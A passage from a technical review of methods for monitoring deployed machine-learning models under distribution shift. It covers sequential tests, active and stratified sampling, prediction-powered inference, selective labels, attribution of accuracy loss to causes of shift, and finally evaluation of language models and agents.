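The rate includes a factor of K because every class needs its own labels, and a factor of log K because all the thresholds have to be right at once. Going from 10 classes to 100 therefore takes 20 times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate in the worst case. The proof doesn't cover methods that choose which class to label next based on earlier results.

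With 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the procedure needs 74 labels per class, a total of 4,440, before all the thresholds are usable. If a class has fewer labels, the procedure has to include that class in every prediction set. Even with 79 labels per class, the prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as sets built from the same labels without the joint guarantee.

Random labelling requires more labels when some classes are rare. With 345 classes, the procedure needs 91 labels per class, or 31,395 in total. Han and colleagues simulated drawing that many at random when the most common classes were ten times as frequent as the rarest. On average, 59% of the thresholds were still unusable.

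### Looking after every label

The calculations so far assume that the team fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. In practice it will want to check whenever new labels arrive, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. When nothing has changed, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, repeated at ten evenly spaced points, still signals a change about 19% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the checks prevents these extra false alarms but makes the test much less sensitive. Under one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas examined, the hundredth check gets an error allowance of about three in a million.

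Their own solution, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, is a confidence sequence. This is a series of bounds, one after each new label, that all hold at the same time with a stated probability. The test works as follows:

1. Use labelled source data to compute an upper bound U on the source error, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ_S.
2. After each target label, compute a lower bound L_t on the target error. With probability at least 1 − δ_T, none of these bounds is ever above the true value.
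3. Raise the alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε_tol, where ε_tol is the increase in error that the user tolerates.

Under any benign shift, the target error is at most the source error plus the tolerance, so a false alarm can happen only if one of the bounds is wrong. The probability of that is at most δ_S + δ_T, no matter how often the team checks.

One way to build such bounds is by betting, as in WATCH. To test whether a model's error rate is at most 15%, start with one unit and multiply it by 1.85 whenever the model is wrong and by 0.85 whenever it is right. At an error rate of exactly 15%, the average multiplier is

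0.15 · 1.85 + 0.85 · 0.85 = 1

so the bet is fair, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the error rate is really 25%, the money typically grows by about 3% per label and reaches 20 units after roughly 100 labels. A test with a fixed sample size and 80% power would need 91. Running the same kind of bet against every possible error rate gives the lower bound, which is the lowest rate that no bet has ruled out.

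Uncertainty about the source error can keep the test from detecting real harm. In the simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1,000 labelled source examples put U about 2.5 points above the measured source error. If the measured error is 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm line is at 17.5%. A target error of 16% is harmful because it exceeds the user's limit of 15%, but the test will probably never detect it, however many target labels arrive, because only more source labels can lower the line.

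Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a digit classifier with a tolerance of 10 points and labels in batches of 50. Moving the digits was the only corruption that was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest one to a person.

When the data drift gradually, the test tracks a running average, which can delay the alarm, as it does for Amoukou and colleagues' monitor. Starting a new test at every label avoids this delay but gives a weaker guarantee, that the wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ labels on average, where δ is the error level of each test. At a δ of 5%, that minimum is only 20 labels, so the user has to set δ much lower.

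### Choosing which examples to label

A team can often learn more from the same number of labels through stratified sampling, which samples groups of examples separately and weights each group's result by its size. Suppose a model is confident on 80% of target images and right about 97% of those, and is right about 62% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90%. Estimating that accuracy to within plus or minus 5 points takes 138 labels if the team samples from all the images at random, but 108 if it divides the labels between the two groups in proportion to their size. The best division gives 42% of the labels to the uncertain fifth of the images and needs only 84 labels in total.

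Finding the best division requires knowing how much the errors vary within each group, and that takes labels too. Active sampling goes further and gives each example its own probability of selection, with higher values where the model seems more likely to be wrong. Reweighting then removes the bias. If z_i is 1 when the model is wrong on example i and 0 otherwise, N is the number of target examples, and each of n draws picks example i with probability q_i, the estimated error is

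(1/n) · Σ z_i / (N · q_i)

An example with twice the average chance of selection counts half as much.

This helps most when errors are rare. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a model at Amazon that is wrong on 0.44% of cases, so 1,000 random labels would contain only four or five errors. The paper's method combines stratification with unequal selection probabilities inside each group. On MNIST, where the model was wrong on 1% of images, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. On a table of credit defaults, where the model was wrong on 19% of cases, 500 labels were as informative as 710 random ones. Unequal probabilities without stratification did better than random sampling on a small set of digits but worse on breast cancer data, where the scores predicted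 the errors poorly.

Those comparisons used ordinary test sets. After a shift, a model's confidence may no longer indicate where it is wrong. Suppose 5% of target images are blurred, and the model is confidently wrong on all of them and right on the rest. If its high confidence gives blurred images a tenth of the average chance of selection, a sample of 100 contains no blurred image 61% of the time, and the estimated error is then zero. The estimate is still correct on average over many samples, because each blurred image drawn counts ten times. But a team normally draws only one sample, and would need about ten times as many labels as with random sampling to get the same precision.

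Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) reduce this risk in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* by mixing active sampling with uniform sampling. In the example, an equal mix would need less than twice as many labels as random sampling, instead of ten times as many. Their method chooses the mix that minimises the estimated variance, while allowing for mistakes in the error scores. In a test on survey data with a poorly trained model, ordinary active sampling did worse than uniform sampling, and their method did better than both. They describe it as never worse than uniform sampling, but the proof is for large samples and requires a good estimate of where the errors are. After an unfamiliar shift, a fixed and generous share of uniform sampling seems safer.

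### Correcting model-made labels

Another way to save true labels is to have a second model label the whole target and use a few true labels to correct it. This is called prediction-powered inference. Let ℓ be the deployed model's error on an example according to the true label, and ℓ̃ its error according to the second model's label. With N unlabelled and n labelled target examples, the estimate is

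error ≈ η · (mean of ℓ̃ on the N) + (mean of ℓ − η · ℓ̃ on the n)

where η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model.

Suppose that η is 1 and that the deployed model disagrees with the second model's labels on 14% of 10,000 images. On 200 other images with true labels, the deployed model's error rate is 11% measured against the true labels and 16% measured against the second model's labels. Using the second model's labels therefore overestimates the error rate by about 5 points, and the corrected estimate is 14 − 5 = 9%.

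The correction removes the second model's bias, even if its labels are poor. The number of labels saved depends on the correlation ρ between ℓ and ℓ̃. With the best η and plenty of unlabelled data, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.7, about 70 true labels give the same precision as 138 would without the second model, and at 0.5 it takes 104. If η is fixed at 1, ℓ and ℓ̃ have equal variance, and their correlation is only 0.3, the team needs 40% more labels than it would without the second model. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) proves that with a well-estimated η the variance is never higher than with true labels alone, at least in large samples. It also extends the method to recall, the false-positive rate and the AUC.

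The true labels have to come from the target data. Source labels would measure the second model's bias on source data, and the shift may have changed that bias. Zou and colleagues offer weighted versions for labelled and unlabelled data with different input distributions, but these require covariate shift.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added this correction to the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas and measured how many fewer labels the test needed on shifted data. At each time step, the test received one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs.

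| Shift | Error passes the limit | Alarm, true labels only | Alarm, with model-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing noise in CIFAR-10 images | step 600 | step 800 | step 760 |
| Harder questions for a language model | step 280 | step 530 | step 500 |

The second model saved 40 labels in the first case and 30 in the second, which shortened the delay by 20% and 12% respectively. A monitor that used no true labels never raised the alarm on the noisy images. On the questions, the alarm came sooner with a stronger labelling model, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small open model. These savings are modest, and the guarantee in most tests was lenient, allowing a false alarm with a probability of up to 25%.

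*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines the correction with active sampling. The method collects true labels where the second model's estimate of the deployed model's error is likely to be wrong, rather than where the error itself is likely to be large. The paper reports more accurate estimates than those from earlier methods on tabular and image data.

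### Late labels and wrong labels

The sequential test also works when labels arrive late or in batches, but an alarm is then based on older predictions. A lender that needs a year to learn whether a loan will be repaid can't detect a fall in accuracy until at least a year after the fall began.

Delay can also bias the sample. Suppose 10% of borrowers default, half of those defaults happen within six months, and the lender counts a loan as good only after a year. After six months, every label the lender has is a default, so a model that approved all these loans seems to be wrong every time. The lender can avoid this by grouping loans by the month it issued them and waiting until every loan in a group is a year old.

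Wrong labels cause an error that a larger sample doesn't reduce. If annotators give the wrong answer to 5% of yes-or-no questions at random, a model with 90% accuracy appears to have

0.90 · 95% + 0.10 · 5% = 86%

If specialists labelled the source data without mistakes and error-prone annotators labelled the new data, the team will see a loss of 4 points that never happened. If the same annotators labelled both, the comparison is nearly fair, and a true fall of 5 points is measured as 4.5 points. Annotators who see the model's answer before giving their own may repeat its mistakes, which makes the model look better than it is. One remedy is to have specialists relabel a random part of the sample. The team can then treat the annotators' labels like model predictions and apply the correction from prediction-powered inference.

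### Labels that exist only for selected cases

A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approves, and a hospital sees test results only for the patients whose doctors order the test. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that selective labels aren't enough to determine a model's average loss without further assumptions. If a lender approves half of its applicants and the model is right on 92% of those, its accuracy on all applicants could be anywhere from 46% to 96%.

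*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) deals with selective labels and covariate shift together. It estimates a model's error at a new hospital from selectively labelled source patients and unlabelled target patients. Suppose half of the source patients are old and half are young, and doctors order the test for 80% of the young and 20% of the old. The model is wrong on 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones. At the new hospital, 70% of patients are old.

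| Correction | Estimated error |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Covariate shift only | 10.5% |
| Selective labels only | 12.5% |
| Both | 15.5% |

The last figure is the true target error. To get it, weight each labelled source patient by

(q(x) / p(x)) · (1 / π(x))

where π(x) is the probability that a source patient with features x has a label. Each old patient counts 1.4/0.2 = 7 times, and each young one 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times.

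Ulichney and Coston also train a model to predict the loss for each patient. They average its predictions over the target patients, then correct that average using the weighted source labels, much as in prediction-powered inference. This makes the estimate less sensitive to small mistakes in the weights or the predictions.

The method rests on four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded features, having a label is unrelated to the outcome.
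- The shift is a covariate shift.
- Every kind of source patient has some chance of getting a label.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common in the target than in the source.

The data can't confirm either of the first two assumptions. The first fails, for example, if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks ill but doesn't record that impression. In simulations, every method Ulichney and Coston tried became increasingly biased as they broke either assumption.

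The method was also tested on intensive-care records, with real patients but simulated outcomes and labels. It had the least bias at the three hospitals with shifted populations, but at two of the hospitals, correcting for only one of the two problems gave about the same total error. With real test results, the method's estimates for some conditions were significantly higher than estimates that ignored the shift. Nobody can check which estimates were closer to the truth, because the missing results don't exist.

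The third assumption often fails too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that if people find a kind of case so easy that they always make the decision that hides the outcome, such cases never appear in the labelled data. A lender could solve this by approving a random 2% of the applicants it would otherwise reject and counting each of them 50 times. That costs money, and the heavy weights make the estimate noisy, but every kind of applicant then has a chance of being labelled, and the estimate no longer depends on unrecorded impressions.

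Doctors often can't run such experiments. After a cardiac arrest, a treatment decision can prevent anyone from learning whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses for those patients and observed outcomes for the others. The guesses may be wrong in the same direction as the original decisions, so a hospital that uses them should report the model's accuracy separately for the two groups.

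## What changed, and which change did the damage?

Labels can show how far accuracy has fallen, but the right repair depends on the cause.

| What changed | Usual repair | What the repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| How common each input is (covariate shift) | Retrain on source examples, reweighted to match the target inputs | A source that covers the target |
| How common each class is (label shift) | Adjust the model's probabilities to the new class frequencies | An estimate of those frequencies |
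| Which labels go with given inputs (concept shift) | Retrain on newly labelled target data, or add a feature that explains the change | New labels or a new feature |
| How software records the inputs (corrupted data) | Fix the software | Finding the fault |

The wrong repair can be worse than none. Take the earlier pneumonia model, which detects 70% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. When 5% of patients have pneumonia, 27% of the patients it flags are ill. If an outbreak raises the share with pneumonia to 20%, the correction for label shift multiplies the odds of illness by

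(0.20 / 0.05) / (0.80 / 0.95) = 4.75

The probability for a flagged patient then rises from 27% to 64%, which is correct.

Now suppose there is no outbreak, but a new X-ray machine doubles the false alarms. The model flags 22.5% of patients, almost the same share as in the outbreak, so the correction gives a flagged patient a 65% probability of being ill. The true probability is 16%. The uncorrected estimate of 27% was 11 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 49 points too high.

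### Comparing the changes on one scale

With some target labels, a team can measure each kind of change separately. Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) propose a method for this, DetectShift, in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*. It uses the KL divergence from source to target for every change, so the sizes are comparable and add up in two ways:

KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y | x) = KL(y) + KL(x | y)

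In the two-group example, group A's share of the inputs falls from 50% to 20% because of either a covariate shift or a label shift.

| Change measured, in nats | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, x | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Labels for given inputs, y given x | 0 | 0.308 |
| Class frequencies, y | 0.066 | 0.501 |
| Inputs within each class, x given y | 0.127 | 0 |
| Inputs and labels together | 0.193 | 0.501 |

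The zeros show which kind of shift occurred, because each kind leaves one of the conditional distributions unchanged. The sizes don't measure harm, though. The label shift is more than twice as large overall, but it raises the model's accuracy by 6 points, while the covariate shift lowers it by 6.

DetectShift trains one domain classifier on the inputs alone and another on inputs and labels together, and converts their probabilities into KL estimates. It gets the two conditional changes by subtraction. If target labels are scarce, the team can first train a classifier on the plentiful unlabelled inputs, then train the classifier that needs labels on just that score and the label.

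DetectShift gets most of its p-values from permutation tests. To test whether the inputs within each class have changed, it shuffles source and target examples only within a class. To test whether the labels for given inputs have changed, it replaces the target labels with random draws from a model of p(y | x). The false-alarm rate of that test is only approximately right, because it depends on how good the model is.

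Polo and colleagues checked DetectShift by changing only the class frequencies in two image collections and a set of product reviews. It detected a shift in every distribution it tested except that of the inputs within each class, which is the correct result for a label shift. One change can therefore cause several tests to detect a shift, and the useful clue to the cause is which test finds none.

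In another experiment, they mixed MNIST digits with up to 50% digits from USPS, another collection. The tests found a change in the inputs but no clear change in the class frequencies or in the labels for given inputs. The team therefore treated the change as a covariate shift, and reweighting the training data improved the classifier. However, the negative results are weaker evidence than the positive one, because each dataset had only about 310 test images and the tests could have missed a small concept shift.

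The method also gave a plausible explanation of shifts in Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020. The inputs drifted from the beginning. After February 2020, a growing part of the total shift came from changes in how often customers paid late and in how late payment related to the inputs. Polo and colleagues speculate that banks' relief measures in the pandemic, such as longer payment intervals, were responsible. The label records whether a customer pays a debt at least 30 days late in the next three months, so a lender could only make this diagnosis months afterwards.

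### Identifying the kind of shift without labels

Hospitals often have to choose a repair before any labels arrive. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, propose a way to distinguish a change in how common a disease is (prevalence shift, another name for label shift) from a change in the images. It uses two tests from *Failing Loudly*. KS tests compare the model's output probabilities, and an MMD test compares image features from a separate network. The procedure is as follows:

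1. Run both kinds of test on the source and target images. If neither finds a difference, stop.
2. Estimate the target class frequencies from the model's outputs, and resample the source data to match them.
3. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ, conclude that only the prevalence has changed.
4. If they still differ, the images have changed. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, conclude that the prevalence has changed as well. Otherwise, conclude that it is a covariate shift alone.

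The procedure needs both output tests and feature tests because they detect different changes. The output tests were better at detecting changes in prevalence, but they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, and only 25% of scanner changes in samples of 250 mammography exams. Most of the feature tests detected at least 80% of those scanner changes. The best features came from networks trained without labels, including one trained only on everyday photographs. A network trained to diagnose a disease learns to ignore much of what differs between scanners.

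Roschewitz and colleagues created shifts by resampling chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They counted how often the procedure gave the right answer in 200 random samples of each shift.

| Shift | Target sample | Correctly identified, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 images | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 images | 95% |
| Scanner or data source | 500 images, or 250 mammography exams | 89% |
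| Prevalence and images together | 1,000 images | 85% |

The average for combined shifts hides large differences between datasets. When both the prevalence and the scanner or data source changed, the procedure was right every time on retinal photographs but only 77% of the time on one of the X-ray collections.

As shown earlier, unlabelled data can't provide evidence for label shift over covariate shift. The procedure can still achieve these rates because it chooses label shift whenever label shift fits. In the two-group example, step 2 would estimate that 12% of the target is positive, and the resampled source would match the target exactly, so the procedure would report a change in prevalence even if the true cause was a covariate shift. This error is less likely with images, because a new scanner changes many features in ways that no mix of healthy and ill patients would reproduce. The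 feature test could therefore reveal the new X-ray machine in the pneumonia example, which the model's outputs alone could not.

The procedure can't identify concept shift. If radiologists adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia and the X-rays stay the same, it finds no shift. It also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, as Roschewitz and colleagues point out, although the two may need different repairs. Their formal definition of prevalence shift contains a slip. It holds p(y | x) fixed, but the resampling step assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same.

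### Dividing the loss between two causes

When several things change at once, a team may want to know how much each change reduced accuracy. The answer depends on how the team calculates it.

Suppose that group A shrinks from 50% to 20% of the inputs. At the same time, the labels in group B change, and the model's error rate there rises from 30% to 45%. Its error rate in A stays at 10%. The overall error rate rises by 18 points, from 20% to 38%.

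If the inputs change first, the error rises from 20% to 26%, and the change in labels adds the remaining 12 points. If the labels change first, the error rises from 20% to 27.5%, and the change in inputs adds 10.5 points. The order matters because B becomes both larger and harder, so each change adds more error when it comes second.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order. They compare the model's source and target error rates on a shared distribution, which favours inputs that are common in both:

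s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The loss then has three parts:

- the change in error from the source inputs to the shared inputs, using source labels
- the change in error from source labels to target labels, on the shared inputs
- the change in error from the shared inputs to the target inputs, using target labels

In the example, the shared distribution is 32% A and 68% B, and the three parts are 3.7, 10.2 and 4.1 points. The inputs account for 7.8 points in all. Other choices of shared distribution are possible, and each gives a different split:

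| Method | Points due to inputs | Points due to labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs change first | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Labels change first | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Average of the two orders | 8.25 | 9.75 |
| Shared distribution above | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Shared distribution proportional to the smaller of p and q | 7.3 | 10.7 |
| Shared distribution proportional to p + q, but only where neither is more than twice the other | 3.0 | 15.0 |

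The last row leaves out A entirely, because A was 2.5 times as common in the source as in the target. Cai and colleagues consider such a cut-off arbitrary and don't use it. They report that the choice of shared distribution makes little difference to their conclusions in practice.

Every row correctly divides the 18-point loss, but each measures something different. A team that can't change who its patients are should look at the 12 points in the first row, which is how much it would gain by restoring the old relation between inputs and labels today. Restoring the old mix of inputs instead would gain 10.5 points. These two gains add up to more than the total loss, so a team can't read the gain from each repair off a single row.

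A shared distribution also helps when some target inputs never occur in the source. For example, the model has no source error rate on images with a new logo, so the team can't calculate the split in which the inputs change first. If some source inputs have also disappeared from the target, the team can't calculate the split in which the labels change first either. In the method of Cai and colleagues, images with the new logo count only towards the third part of the loss. If that part is large, labelling more of the unfamiliar inputs may help. If the first part is large, the team could reweight the source data, and if the second is large, it could collect new labels or look for a missing feature.

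The method needs enough target labels to evaluate the model, but it doesn't need enough to train a new one. It uses a domain classifier to weight the examples. Each source example counts in proportion to the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example in proportion to the probability that it came from the source.

Cai and colleagues tried this on models that predict from US census records whether someone has a job:

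- A model trained in West Virginia without information about education was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed much of the loss to the labels. Adding education as a feature and retraining on West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.
- A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was right 66% of the time on the general population. The method attributed most of the loss to unfamiliar inputs, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%.
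- When young people were only over-represented in the training data, the first part of the loss was larger. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

These results show that the method can lead to a good repair, but the researchers had built each shift, so they knew what was wrong. An analyst who saw only that the labels had changed in Maryland would still have to think of education.

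The method also showed why a repair failed. Domain-adversarial training makes a network's features look alike in source and target. On satellite images from different years and regions, this training reduced the loss due to changes in the features, but the loss due to changes in the relationship between features and labels grew. Accuracy on the target was no better than with ordinary training.

### Dividing the loss among many causes

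"The inputs changed" is often too vague to act on. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the loss among the mechanisms in a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. Each mechanism is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes, such as blood pressure given age. A mechanism's share of the loss is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory:

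share of d = average, over all orders of change, of (error after d changes − error just before)

With two mechanisms, this is the average over the two orders in the table above. The shares add up to the total loss. A mechanism that hasn't changed gets zero, and a change that helped the model gets a negative share. The method estimates the error for each combination of changed and unchanged mechanisms by reweighting source examples. The number of combinations doubles with each extra mechanism, so large graphs require approximations.

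The user has to supply the graph, and the answer depends on the direction of its arrows. In the two-group example of label shift, the share of positives fell from 60% to 12% and accuracy rose from 80% to 86%. If the disease causes the symptom that defines the groups, only the disease's frequency has changed, and it is credited with all 6 points. If the arrow is reversed, both the group sizes and the labels within each group appear to have changed, and their Shapley values are 4.7 and 1.3 points. Zhang and colleagues note that observational data generally can't determine the direction, so the user needs to know how the data arise.

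They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing some of the older patients, and applied it to hospitals in the South, using data from only 250 patients there. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, worsened by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to the change in patients' ages.

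Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then improved the score in the South by 10.8%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 target patients, with or without the original source data. The result confirms that the method can find a change the researchers planted. Nobody knows the true shares of the other mechanisms, which together accounted for about 70% of the loss. The estimates also varied noticeably because of the weighting, and Zhang and colleagues recommend evaluating the method further before using it in practice.

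*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) splits the loss in performance between inputs and labels, then estimates how much of each part individual variables can explain. A variable that has shifted a lot may explain very little, because the model may hardly use it.

### Which kind is common in practice?

Tables and images seem to differ in which changes are common. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the labels for given inputs are common in tables because tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. In computer vision, changes in the inputs are common because people label different images consistently.

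The case studies above fit this pattern. Missing information about education produced a concept shift between West Virginia and Maryland, and the shift largely disappeared when the researchers added that information. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the loss on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, to changes in the images, though they assumed that the image determines the label because pathologists diagnose from the image. If the pattern holds more widely, Roschewitz and colleagues take a smaller risk by leaving concept shift out of the possible answers for X-rays than they would for loan applications.

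Researchers have therefore developed tools specifically for concept shift in tables. WhyShift, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the relation between inputs and labels separately in source and target, then compares the two. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) points out that the target estimate may be poor when target labels are few. It instead looks for a small set of features that accounts for the difference

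Δ(x) = g(μ_T(x)) − g(μ_S(x))

where μ_S(x) and μ_T(x) are the average labels for input x in the source and target, and g sets the scale, such as log-odds. If a recession reduced repayment only among construction workers, Δ would depend only on the applicant's occupation. A lender would then know whose loans to review first and which applicants to sample for new labels.

### Describing the change to a person

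A domain classifier can rank unusual examples, but a person must still do much of the work of turning that list into a repair. For tables, the usual first step is to compare each feature's average before and after the shift. Averages can hide a change that affects groups differently. If blood pressure falls by 5 points in half the patients and rises by 5 in the other half, the average stays the same.

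*Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) proposes explaining a shift with a transport map, which moves each source example to a matching place in the target, like the transport plan used to compute the Wasserstein distance. An unrestricted map may be too complicated to interpret, so the user limits it. A k-sparse map changes at most k features. A k-cluster map divides the examples into k groups and shows how each group moved, so a map with two clusters could reveal the opposite changes in blood pressure. For images, where individual pixels mean little, the paper suggests showing a source image next to a version altered to look like the target.

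*GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) describes in words how two sets of images differ. It generates candidate sentences, partly with a language model, and then selects those that best summarise the difference.

Other methods search for subgroups on which a model does badly, but Zhang and colleagues observe that these methods don't study changes in the data. If a model has always done badly on blurred photographs, blur explains a fall in accuracy only if blurred photographs have become more common or the model has become worse at them.

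An explanation can describe a shift accurately without helping anyone choose a repair. The selector in GSCLIP measures how well a sentence fits two datasets, not whether the sentence helps readers make better decisions. Testing that would take an experiment in which some engineers receive the explanation, others receive only the alarm, and both groups have to restore the model's accuracy. The successful repairs by Cai and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues don't show that explanations help, because the people who chose the repairs had created the shifts.

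### When the population and the software change together

All the methods so far assume that the recorded inputs are accurate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the software that records it. In one example, a music-streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, or the software may have failed to match users to their listening records and entered zeros.

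Suppose 20% of users are inactive and half of them leave, while 5% of active users leave, so 14% leave overall. A fault then records zero activity for half of all users, so 60% of users now look inactive. Importance weighting treats the zeros as real and estimates that 32% will leave, but the true rate is still 14%.

Optimal transport, another way to estimate performance, makes the opposite assumption, that only the recording has changed. It therefore pairs target inputs with source examples and keeps the source labels. Leest and colleagues tried both methods on the subscriber data. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

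| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set activity to zero for half of the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works only when its assumption holds, and when both changes occur, assuming no change gives a better estimate than either. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on labelled source data:

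1. Use the software's own records to find out which faults occurred and how often, such as the share of failed look-ups.
2. Introduce the same faults at the same rates into the source data.
3. Reweight the source examples so that the features untouched by the faults match the target.
4. Run the model on the altered source data and compare its answers with the labels.
5. To estimate what a repair would gain, repeat the test without that fault and subtract.

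They tested the method on 12 datasets from TableShift and on records of subscribers, taxi trips and loans. These datasets contained real differences between populations or periods, and the team added simulated faults. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the faults caused missing values.

| Method | TableShift | Subscribers | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
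| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Reproduce only the population change | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Reproduce only the faults | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both changes was usually best for other faults and measures too. One exception was the F1 score on loans with missing values, where assuming no change did better. In the table, reproducing both changes also beats optimal transport on loans, but by too little to matter.

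Including the population change in estimates of what a repair would gain reduced their average error in every combination of dataset, type of fault and measure. When the subscriber data had missing values, the error in the estimated accuracy gain fell from 1.6 to 0.9 points.

These estimates proved useful in a simulated 12-week deployment, where fixing the most conspicuous fault each time could have wasted effort or made the model worse. The researchers introduced five faults, and labels arrived only after 37 days. In week 6, user-profile look-ups failed for many users, but fixing them would have gained little. Correcting a faulty table of payment types would have gained the most. In week 9, the best repair was to correct the currency units. The method identified this repair, but a test that ignored the population change gave it a slightly negative value. In week 12, replacing out-of-date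 activity data would have lowered the F1 score.

The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled in a week, and performance fell even without the simulated faults. Leest and colleagues didn't establish the cause. Their reweighting assumes that users with the same unaffected features still behave as before, so it can't reproduce a concept shift among them.

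The main experiments also assume that engineers have correctly identified every fault. In a separate test with four simultaneous faults, the performance estimates improved as the team specified more of the faults. With only one specified, the estimates were more accurate than importance weighting for every dataset and measure. The team didn't test what happens when engineers identify the wrong fault. It leaves trials on real incidents to future research, including how much work the method takes and whether engineers find the estimates useful.

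## How is shift assessed when a system writes text or takes actions?

A classifier picks one answer from a fixed list, and a label shows whether it is right. A language model, a neural network that writes text, can answer the same request well or badly in thousands of wordings. An agent, a language model that can use tools such as a web browser, may finish a task correctly but delete someone's files in the process. Developers often need to know how often these systems do something unwanted, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. People can't read millions of replies, so another language model usually grades them, and developers use its grades in place of true labels.

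The source distribution is also harder to define, because developers rarely fit a language model to one labelled dataset. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) therefore avoids the term "in-distribution" and distinguishes "seen" tasks, which have labelled data, from "unseen" ones. For a safety test, the source is in effect the set of prompts developers used to measure the model's behaviour, and the target is the set of requests the model receives in use.

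### Tasks with a correct answer

Some text can be marked right or wrong. If a model turns a question into a database query, a program can run the query and compare the result with the correct one. Pham and colleagues tested their MetaEvaluator, which learns from other models' known accuracy, on five language models that write such queries. Its accuracy estimates were off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 15.9 for the difference of confidences and 17.7 for average thresholded confidence. With access only to the output text of five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, its error was 4.7 points. MetaEvaluator still needs the new model's scores on some labelled datasets.

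Agreement between models may also help estimate performance on such tasks. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies this method to foundation models, but reports that the linear relationship it relies on, between accuracy on the original and shifted data, does not hold for some datasets, such as the question-answering set SearchQA. For free text, someone must first define agreement, since two models can refuse a request in different words. Two models can also agree when both give a harmful answer.

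Another option is to measure dispersion, which is how widely a model's internal representations spread out. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tested on one unfamiliar dataset had a dispersion of 0.089 on sets of questions it answered perfectly and 0.076 on sets where it got 30% right. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.194 and 0.190, a difference of less than two standard errors. The scale also varies between models, so a user would need labelled examples to convert dispersion into accuracy.

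None of these results shows that the methods can estimate how often a reply is harmful. A model can be confident in a harmful answer because the answer is correct. The disagreement-based monitors, Detectron, D3M and CALD, also rely on class predictions and were tested on classifiers.

### The rate of a rare failure

Suppose a developer tries 3,000 test prompts and none fail. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when r is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% for prompts like those.

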